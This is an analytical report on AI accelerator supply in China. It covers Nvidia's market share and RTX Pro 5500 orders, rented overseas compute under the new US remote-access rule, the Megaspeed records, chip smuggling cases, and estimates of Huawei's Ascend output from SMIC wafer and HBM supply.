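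The last row shows the opposite case, counting only data-center chips. Nvidia would have 178,000 units, and Huawei would have shipped more than three times as many. This would be much closer to the forecasts from Bernstein, which gave Nvidia 8% of the market in 2026, and TrendForce, which gave Chinese makers about 90%. Much of the disagreement between these firms and IDC could therefore be about whether to count a graphics card in a server as an AI accelerator.

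IDC probably counted a large part of the million cards, because Nvidia's accounts allow for very few official sales of data-center chips in China. IDC's figures imply about 1.67 million Nvidia units there from July 2025 to June 2026, which is enough to include the whole million.

It probably missed some too. A server manufacturer can report machines with workstation cards as AI servers, but a distributor that sells a gaming card to a trader may never learn that it ended up in a data center. So Nvidia's share of all the cards and chips that Chinese data centers received for AI work was probably somewhat above 34%, though 47% looks too high.

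### Six million orders for the RTX Pro 5500

A week after the Financial Times story, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s at about $11,400 each, or over $35 billion in total. Reuters also reported that orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million. Both totals come from two people familiar with the matter, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. The three companies did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026).

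The companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's website lists the RTX Pro 5500 as a professional desktop GPU, but the card draws up to 600 watts and Nvidia also designed it for server racks. DoNews concludes that the cards will go into company server rooms.

The $11,400 price seems to be discounted. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* found the card listed at $17,999 in November. At $11,400 it costs about $136 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $156 for an RTX 5090 at $5,000. An inference company that bought the workstation card would also need fewer servers for the same amount of memory.

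Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. None of these cards can be in IDC's count for the first half of 2026, and they can add almost nothing to the second half, so the recovery in GPU shipments that IDC forecasts for then has to come from other products.

Tansun Technology, a Chinese company that provides technology services to financial firms, also announced a deal for 20,000 of the cards, and its shares rose 12% on October 9, according to Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026). Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026) reports that Tansun warned in an October 13 stock exchange filing that shortages or foreign technology controls could delay or reduce the delivery. A listed company's filing is much better evidence than an anonymous remark, but 20,000 cards are only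 about 0.3% of the reported total.

### How many cards Nvidia will deliver

Nvidia warned customers and partners that it could not guarantee that it would fill the orders. One of Reuters' sources said the company had told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had requested. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards for all Chinese customers, or 150,000 to 300,000 for the three large companies.

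Another source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million RTX Pro 5500s for the whole world in 2027. If both sources are right, China would get only 10% to 20% of that maximum. Nvidia might be reserving most of the cards for other countries, or it might expect to make far fewer than 3 million. Two of the sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, for Rubin, its next data-center platform.

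In early November, Bloomberg reported that Chinese customers would receive far fewer cards over the next few months, "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of those they had ordered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. One percent of 6 million cards is 60,000.

The outlook had not necessarily worsened. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives the period as four months, ending in early 2027. Commercial deliveries start only in the first quarter, so they would cover about two of those months. At 60,000 cards every two months, Nvidia would deliver 360,000 in a year, or 6% of the orders, which is within the range that Reuters reported. If Nvidia spread the 60,000 evenly over all four months and kept to that pace, it would deliver 180,000 in a year, or 3%.

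Tom's Hardware also writes that the orders had risen from $35 billion to $70 billion, but these figures cover different groups of buyers. The $35 billion was for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone. Reuters had already reported in October more than 6 million orders from China as a whole, worth at least $68 billion at $11,400 each. The November report is therefore weak evidence that demand was still growing.

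### The similar card that few wanted in 2025

A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, which some reports call the RTX 6000D and which performed similarly to the RTX Pro 5500. Free Malaysia Today's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) described demand as "lukewarm" when it reported the Chinese regulator's order to stop buying the card. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) reported that several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the cards. That was far fewer than the 700,000 H20s in Caijing's estimate for 2024.

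Buyers thought the RTX Pro 6000D cost too much for what it could do, Kwon reports. Stan adds that they hoped Washington would soon allow something better. One candidate was the B30A, a data-center chip that Nvidia was developing for China. People familiar with the plans expected it to cost about twice as much as the H20, which sold for $10,000 to $12,000, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy*. One of them said it could be up to six times as powerful as the H20, and Chinese companies considered that a good deal.

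By late 2026 that hope had faded, and computing power was still scarce. Nvidia had stopped making the RTX Pro 6000D, and the card's price in China had doubled. Beijing had softened its position. In late September, the industry ministry asked some companies how many RTX Pro 5500s they wanted and why, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, according to DoNews.

Since the two cards perform about equally well, a better product cannot explain the change in demand. The shortage and the ministry's attitude probably both contributed, but the reports do not show how much each did. Either way, the weak demand of 2025 is poor evidence that Chinese companies had stopped needing Nvidia.

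### How far the orders overstate demand

Six million cards would be more than the roughly 4.76 million AI accelerators, of all makes, that IDC's forecast implies China will receive in 2026. The orders are also about a hundred times the tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds that companies were considering in 2025. Part of that increase is probably due to buyers who expected rationing and ordered more than they needed.

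A company that needs 10,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of what it orders has a reason to order 100,000. If every customer does this, a supplier with enough cards to meet the entire need would still fill only 10% of orders. The shortage may therefore be less severe than a low fill rate suggests. Orders for 6 million cards could reflect a real need for 6 million, or for only 600,000 if all buyers multiplied their orders by ten.

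Buyers would have more reason to inflate their orders if deposits were small and cancellation was free. They might also place the same order with several server makers and keep whichever arrives first. The ministry's request may have given them another reason to ask for more than they needed, because officials might approve less than a company requested.

Large Chinese companies have previously bought more chips than they needed. ByteDance once stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of Nvidia chips and later sold some to Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Caijing magazine report cited in Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. If these companies can resell chips to one another, ordering more than they need is less risky.

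The anonymous sources may know the order book well but still be unable to tell how many of the orders are real. Reuters cited two or three people for most of its claims and said they were not authorized to speak. Bloomberg's total of about 6 million lends some support to theirs, but both may come from the same Nvidia figures. Reports of a shortage also help anyone selling the cards to charge more, and help Nvidia argue that US controls reduce its sales.

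Prices and completed purchases are better evidence of demand than orders, because buyers have to pay. The doubling in the price of the discontinued RTX Pro 6000D points to a real shortage. So does the rise in RTX 5090 prices, though gamers, hoarding and the cost of memory chips could account for part of it. The Financial Times's figure of a million cards also comes from unnamed sources, but it refers to reported purchases, so it is better evidence than the 6 million orders of how much Nvidia hardware Chinese companies were willing to pay for.

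## Nvidia chips used from abroad or imported illegally

Chinese companies can train models on Nvidia chips outside China by renting time on them in data centers in Malaysia or Singapore. IDC's count of shipments to data centers in China presumably excludes those chips, so Nvidia's 34% share probably understates how much Chinese companies depend on its hardware. Some restricted chips also enter China illegally, and IDC may have missed those too.

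### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

In a rental, a company abroad owns the chips and runs the data center, and the customer uses them over the internet. Chinese companies do some of their most demanding work this way. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new models in Southeast Asian data centers. By August 2026, BIS was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links Washington's interest in the practice to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

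Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists the drawbacks of renting: limited allocations, cross-border delays, less freedom to customize systems and sometimes queues.

Estimates of rented capacity usually use H100-equivalents, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch counts rented computing power under the cloud company that supplies it, so its ownership figures don't show how much Chinese companies rent.

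The most direct estimate is in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian site ServerNews that cites the South China Morning Post for the amount of foreign cloud capacity available to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply of compute, including rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the number of chips available to rent worldwide.

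| Source | What the figure covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ServerNews | Foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 | 1 million |
| ServerNews | The same, by the end of 2027 | 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk | All computing power available to China, owned or rented | 2.8 million (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million) |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Chips sold from 2022 to 2025 that are commercially available to rent worldwide | 9 million |

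The two figures of 2.8 million measure different things and match only by coincidence. Chinese companies could reach 9 million only by renting every available chip, so that figure is a poor estimate of how many they do rent. One million is more plausible and fits within ChinaTalk's total, most of which is domestic chips and cloud access, but it is a second-hand figure. The forecast for 2027 dates from October 2026, before Washington restricted rentals.

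### The law on renting

Until November 2026, US rules did not fully cover foreign companies that kept restricted chips and sold Chinese customers computing time on them. Many of these rentals therefore seemed legal, but their legality is now in dispute. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the new US rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies.

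The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies when a supplier knows that the chips serving Chinese companies in one data center, or a group of linked ones, will total more than 12 million TPP. That works out to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. A data center that starts serving Chinese companies after it receives its chips also needs a license once it passes the threshold.

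BIS will review applications case by case. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, which works out to a deadline of February 17, 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance and Alibaba may therefore be able to keep renting chips to recommend videos and products, but they would need licensed suppliers for large-scale model training.

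### Nvidia's 51% requirement and the rush in November

Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals. On November 3, the Financial Times reported that the company was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) adds that the newspaper cited five people and that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and only for new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

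Accounts differ on what the 51% measures. *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a share of revenue, while a later report describes a limit of half of a provider's GPUs. A provider could meet one requirement but not the other if its Chinese customers pay more per GPU than its other customers. Providers that depend on Chinese business would find either requirement hard to meet. One Singapore group said it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the US, according to *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

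Chinese companies were soon trying to reserve capacity, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), a Reuters story from November 12 that cites three unnamed people. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve Nvidia chips abroad, other companies had contacted data center operators, and smaller AI labs were considering doing the same. They feared that a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, would lead Washington to tighten its rules. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) adds that they were worried about a bill called the Remote Access Security Act.

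BIS released its own rule four days after the Reuters story. The story describes inquiries and internal discussions rather than signed contracts, so it is evidence of demand but not of how much capacity anyone secured.

By late November, some sellers of Nvidia chips were stricter than Nvidia itself and would not supply cloud providers that rented any of the chips' capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Owners put thousands of B300s up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese firms, and B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month. The fall suggests that Chinese customers had made up enough of the market that excluding them affected prices, although new supply could also have contributed.

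### What the Megaspeed records show

Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. The main story, carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), describes the total as contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls on China. The accompanying list of deals, carried by The Straits Times as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), shows that the total also includes deposits, loans, amendments, data center leases and overlapping deals, so the hardware Megaspeed bought must be worth much less.

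The largest chip orders on the list total about $2.4 billion. The table combines orders for the same type of chip. Asterisks mark figures calculated by assuming 72 chips in each GB300 module and eight in each of the other units.

| Equipment | Units | Value | Price per unit* | Chips* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 modules | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 |
| H100 servers | 3,450 | $843 million | $244,000 | 27,600 |
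| H200 servers | 3,066 | $746 million | $243,000 | 24,500 |
| H800 units | 166 | $42 million | $253,000 | 1,300 |
| Total | – | $2.4 billion | – | 71,400 |

These chips would equal about 99,000 H100s, or roughly a tenth of the million H100-equivalents in the ServerNews estimate. Some of the orders may overlap, and Reuters could not establish which ones the suppliers filled.

Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits totaling $3.64 billion: $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. The Straits Times describes the second sum as a deposit, but AsiaOne describes it as an order. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028.

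Two other entries in the Alibaba section of the list closely match hardware orders. One is a $1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by the end of February 2026. That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules, the 16-bit speed of a 72-chip GB300 rack. The other covers 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the H200 servers in one of Megaspeed's orders. Megaspeed therefore probably ordered this equipment to serve Alibaba. The capacity in the first agreement alone would be about 60 times the new US licensing threshold if the chips were in one data center or in linked ones.

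The records do not show that hardware reached China, who used the computing power, or whether Chinese companies used it remotely. Reuters also could not determine whether Megaspeed or its suppliers obtained any export licenses they needed.

The allegations against Apex and Megaspeed go beyond what is on record. The US government blacklisted both companies on November 23 over concerns that they might divert advanced equipment to unauthorized users. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Press reports also alleged that Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, helped arrange illegal chip deals, but Reuters could not verify the claims. The reports led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and he returned 11 days later.

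In its own reporting on Megaspeed, The New York Times traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Alice Huang, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. The newspaper also described how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*. That account supports the link the matching entries suggest. But evidence of running chips abroad for a Chinese customer is not evidence of smuggling them into China.

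Nvidia told Reuters that it was cooperating with congressional investigations and had answered Washington's request for documents about Megaspeed. "Our policy is to comply with export control restrictions," its spokesperson said. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought much of its equipment from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company. Nvidia said it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

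### Estimates and prosecutions of illegal imports

Shipping a restricted chip to China without a license breaks US law, unlike most rentals before November 2026. The number of smuggled chips is even less certain than the amount of rented capacity because buyers and sellers both have reasons to hide the trade.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) uses press reports and other public evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is only a rough guide because the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom. The estimate also predates the latest chips and rules. ChinaTalk calls the role of smuggled chips in China's supply "non-negligible".

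Criminal cases give firmer amounts, but only for the trade that investigators find. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case in which the defendants had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, which would be some 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty.

In a much larger case in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. At $243,000 to $600,000 per eight-chip server, that would be 33,000 to 82,000 chips. The $2.5 billion is an allegation, so it is weaker evidence than the amount in the Texas case. If the charges are accurate, one group accounted for a large part of the trade that Grunewald and Fist estimated for a whole year.

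### Black-market prices

In October 2026, a "rack" of B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market and $2.8 million in China, or 4.7 times as much, according to Financial Times figures cited by Sputnik. The rack was probably an eight-chip server, because a 72-chip GB300 module cost $3.2 million in Megaspeed's orders. If so, each chip cost about $75,000 abroad and $350,000 in China.

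The gap between Chinese and foreign prices had widened sharply. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that eight-chip B200 racks sold in China for about 50% more than similar products in the US. The later figure of 4.7 times the foreign price is for the B300, a newer chip, so the comparison is imperfect, but such a large increase is hard to explain without a growing shortage or a much higher risk of getting caught. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, links the price to shortages of both rented capacity and cards that comply with US rules.

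The $2.8 million price suggests that illegal imports fell far short of demand, since plentiful supply would have pushed it closer to the foreign price plus the cost and risk of smuggling. But the price doesn't show how many chips were sold, because a few desperate buyers could pay that much in a very small market.

### Adding rented chips to the 34%

IDC counts chips shipped in six months, so the fairest comparison adds only the chips that Chinese companies began renting in the same period. Nobody has published that number. The table's low case uses the 249 GB300 modules and assumes they went into service on time. The other two cases assume that Chinese companies started renting the full million H100-equivalents during 2026, half of them by June. This is a high estimate, because they were already renting some before the year began. Every case assumes that all the rented chips are Nvidia's,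 and all the shares are calculations.

| Rented chips added | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (the GB300 modules) | 34% | 28% | 62% |
| 200,000 (half a million H100-equivalents, as Blackwell chips) | 40% | 26% | 57% |
| 500,000 (half a million H100-equivalents, as H100s or H200s) | 47% | 23% | 50% |

Nvidia's share of the chips newly available to Chinese companies was therefore probably between 34% and 47%. Illegal imports would add less. At the median estimated pace for 2024, they would total 70,000 chips in six months, which would raise the 34% to 36% if IDC had counted none of them.

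Rented chips matter more when the market is measured by computing power than by units, because most of Nvidia's 678,000 accelerators in China were probably gaming or workstation cards. If all 678,000 matched the RTX 5880 Ada, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of about 190,000 H100s. Half a million rented H100-equivalents would have more than two and a half times that speed.

A million rented H100-equivalents would be 36% of China's total supply using ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million, and between 21% and 56% across its range. These percentages are rough because they combine figures from two sources that may not cover the same date.

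The November rule could raise Nvidia's share of shipments to China in IDC's count even if Chinese companies' total use of Nvidia's computing power falls. This would happen if they lose access to the chips they rent abroad and buy Nvidia workstation cards to use in China.

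## How many AI chips Huawei can make

Huawei does not regularly publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so there is no company figure to compare with the 572,000 that IDC counted for the first half of 2026. But estimates of its supply of dies and memory give an upper limit on how many it could have finished.

### The Ascend chips of 2026

The 910C was Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025. Its successor, the 950, comes in two versions that use the same dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill (processing the prompt) and the 950DT is for decode (generating the answer). The specifications below are from Epoch AI.

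| Chip | Production | Dies | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025, probably continuing in 2026 | Two of about 665 mm² | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s |
| 950PR | In mass production by early 2026 | Two of about 400 mm² | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s |
| 950DT | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 | Two of about 400 mm² | 96 or 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s |

Huawei announced that the 950PR would use memory of its own design. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* described this as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) meant to compete with HBM from the Korean makers SK Hynix and Samsung. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. In a purported picture of the chip, the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei can make the 950PR without HBM, its scarcest component.

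### How Huawei's suppliers make a chip

Huawei's main foundry (contract chipmaker) is SMIC, the largest in China. SMIC prints the dies on silicon wafers, then a packaging company mounts two working dies beside the HBM stacks on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. A fault at this stage can waste good dies and HBM. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work.

The finished chips go into servers, and Huawei links many of these chips into larger systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its Atlas 900 "supernodes" to over 20 customers by September 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). If each had 384 chips, they contained about 115,000 chips in total, or a seventh of the Huawei chips that IDC counted for 2025.

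The next system, the Atlas 950, connects up to 8,192 chips, and Huawei has also announced a cluster of 500,000 chips. A cluster of that size would use nearly all the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026.

### SMIC's capacity and yield

Export controls prevent SMIC from buying machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Even so, its newest process, N+3, packs transistors as densely as TSMC's older N6 process, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Huawei uses N+3 for the 950.

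Estimates of how many wafers SMIC can process differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) put its capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. But in February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* put the whole country's output of such chips at under 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years (date from Reuters, *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*, 2026). Nikkei gave no period for the wafer numbers, but Tom's Hardware reads them as monthly.

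Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output, because new production lines take time to reach full use. SemiAnalysis's figure may also be too high. According to Tom's Hardware, the Swiss bank UBS estimated that all Chinese lines for 28-nanometer and more advanced chips could start only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis's 45,000 for the most advanced chips alone would take up at least 90% of that capacity.

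SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026, and three plants dedicated to Huawei's chips were due to start production between late 2025 and the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized by TrendForce (2025). *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (heise online) reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, may add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

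Little of this could have affected Huawei's shipments in the first half. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Production of a chip delivered in June 2026 would therefore have started around October 2025.

The number of working dies also depends on yield, the share of dies that have no fatal defect. Defects land more or less at random, so large dies are more likely to have one:

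yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

*D* is the number of defects per square millimeter and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect rate, 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The calculated yield would be about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's.

A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size or 143 of the 950's, allowing for waste at the edge. At these yields, about 14 of the 910C dies or 50 of the 950 dies are good. So Huawei can make more than three times as many 950s as 910Cs from the same number of wafers, which is probably why it chose smaller dies.

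### The stock of TSMC dies

In addition to its supply from SMIC, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo.

These dies fit both the 910C, which uses two, and the older 910B, which uses one. SemiAnalysis puts Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. That works out to about 2 million dies. Even if all of them had come from TSMC, Huawei would have had up to 900,000 left for 2026, minus any lost in packaging. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months, by about June 2026.

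SMIC was also making more dies than Huawei could use. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but Huawei did not have enough memory to finish them all. Some of the chips Huawei shipped in early 2026 may therefore contain dies that had been in storage for months.

IDC's count of Chinese suppliers' chips doesn't show where the parts came from. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

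### Memory from stockpiles and from CXMT

China imported about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls on the memory took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the imports were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

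Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each. With a packaging yield of 80%, they used 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks could support another 280,000 910Cs, again allowing for packaging losses.

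Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM for some of its 2025 chips and saved part of the stockpile. It infers the amount of smuggling from unusual revenue increases at two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate "highly speculative".

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has been slow to replace imported HBM. At the end of 2025, it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, according to *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). Wang and colleagues expect this to reach nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and about 55,000 a year later. One reason for the slow start may be that ordinary memory has lately earned higher margins than HBM, but they expect government pressure to move more of CXMT's capacity to HBM.

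CXMT's total output is growing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, which its chief executive attributed to higher capacity as well as higher prices (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). The article gives no figure for HBM, so this is weak evidence about Huawei's supply.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They concluded that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026, and that its output would fall. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 is about twice the number of chips they thought CXMT's memory could support in the full year.

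The forecast probably went wrong because Huawei changed its product. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory, such as LPDDR, but thought it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei appears to have used it anyway, in a chip for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth. The 950DT also eases the HBM shortage by using four stacks instead of eight, though each stack must hold more data.

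### Calculating Huawei's output

The number of chips that a supply of wafers can support is:

chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

For the 950, the example below uses the die count and yield calculated above and assumes that SMIC gives Ascend 5,000 wafers a month, a quarter of Nikkei's upper limit for China's output:

5,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 = about 1.5 million chips

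The low case uses the same number of wafers for the larger 910C. The high case uses 20,000 wafers a month, the most that Ascend would need in Patel and colleagues' main scenario.

| | Low case | Example | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 910C | 950 | 950 |
| Wafers per month for Ascend | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% | 35% |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 2 | 2 |
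| Chips per year | 432,000 | 1.5 million | 6.0 million |
| Chips in six months, if 80% survive packaging | 173,000 | 601,000 | 2.4 million |

The example's result is within about 5% of IDC's 572,000, but this is weak confirmation because the result is proportional to the number of wafers SMIC gives Huawei, which SMIC does not disclose.

To reach IDC's figure of 572,000 chips shipped in six months, Huawei would have needed about 4,800 wafers a month if all the chips were 950s, or about 16,600 if they were all 910Cs. Using 4,800 is plausible even if China's total output was under 20,000 wafers a month. Using 16,600 would have taken most of that output, and SMIC also makes phone processors for Huawei and AI chips for other companies. If Nikkei's figure is right, Huawei therefore probably relied on the smaller 950 dies, stored dies or both.

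Memory gives a tighter limit. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 consists of four parts:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | – | 1.5 million |

The 950DT was not due until late in the year, so Huawei's shipments in the first half must have been mostly 950PRs and 910Cs. If Huawei made those two chips at a steady rate, it finished about 590,000 by the end of June, only 3% more than IDC counted. This check is partly circular, because half of the annual total is Huawei's own reported shipping plan for the 950PR, and IDC may also have used information from Huawei.

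Sources disagree about whether memory or SMIC's capacity is the main bottleneck. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI say it is memory. Nikkei Asia's sources point to a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity, as does the headline of Liang and Li (2026), *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*.

The main shortage may differ by company. Chinese officials help decide which designers get SMIC's advanced capacity, and Huawei gets the most support, according to Nikkei Asia. Huawei may therefore have enough wafers but too little memory, while smaller designers struggle to get wafers at all. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). But that percentage appears to cover the whole company, including its many older lines, so it doesn't show whether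 the advanced lines are full.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, the lowest prominent estimate for 2025. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

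| Source | Period | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Production capacity |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs made |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascends made |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped, forecast in September |
| IDC | 2025 | 812,000 | Chips shipped to data centers in China |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000 | 910Cs planned |
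| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies planned |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends made |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 572,000 | Chips shipped to data centers in China |

Three of the figures for 2025 are within 2% of one another, which is good evidence that Huawei shipped around 800,000 chips that year. SemiAnalysis published its forecast seven months before Reuters reported IDC's count, so it was not repeating that count, although IDC's analysts could have read the forecast.

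Kessler's estimate of 200,000 was almost certainly too low if it covered all the Ascend chips Huawei could finish that year. He may have meant only chips with dies made in China, which would exclude those made with Huawei's stock of TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues called the figure "significantly off the mark" but did not say where it came from. Kessler also had a reason to prefer a low number, since his bureau enforces the export controls meant to limit Huawei's output.

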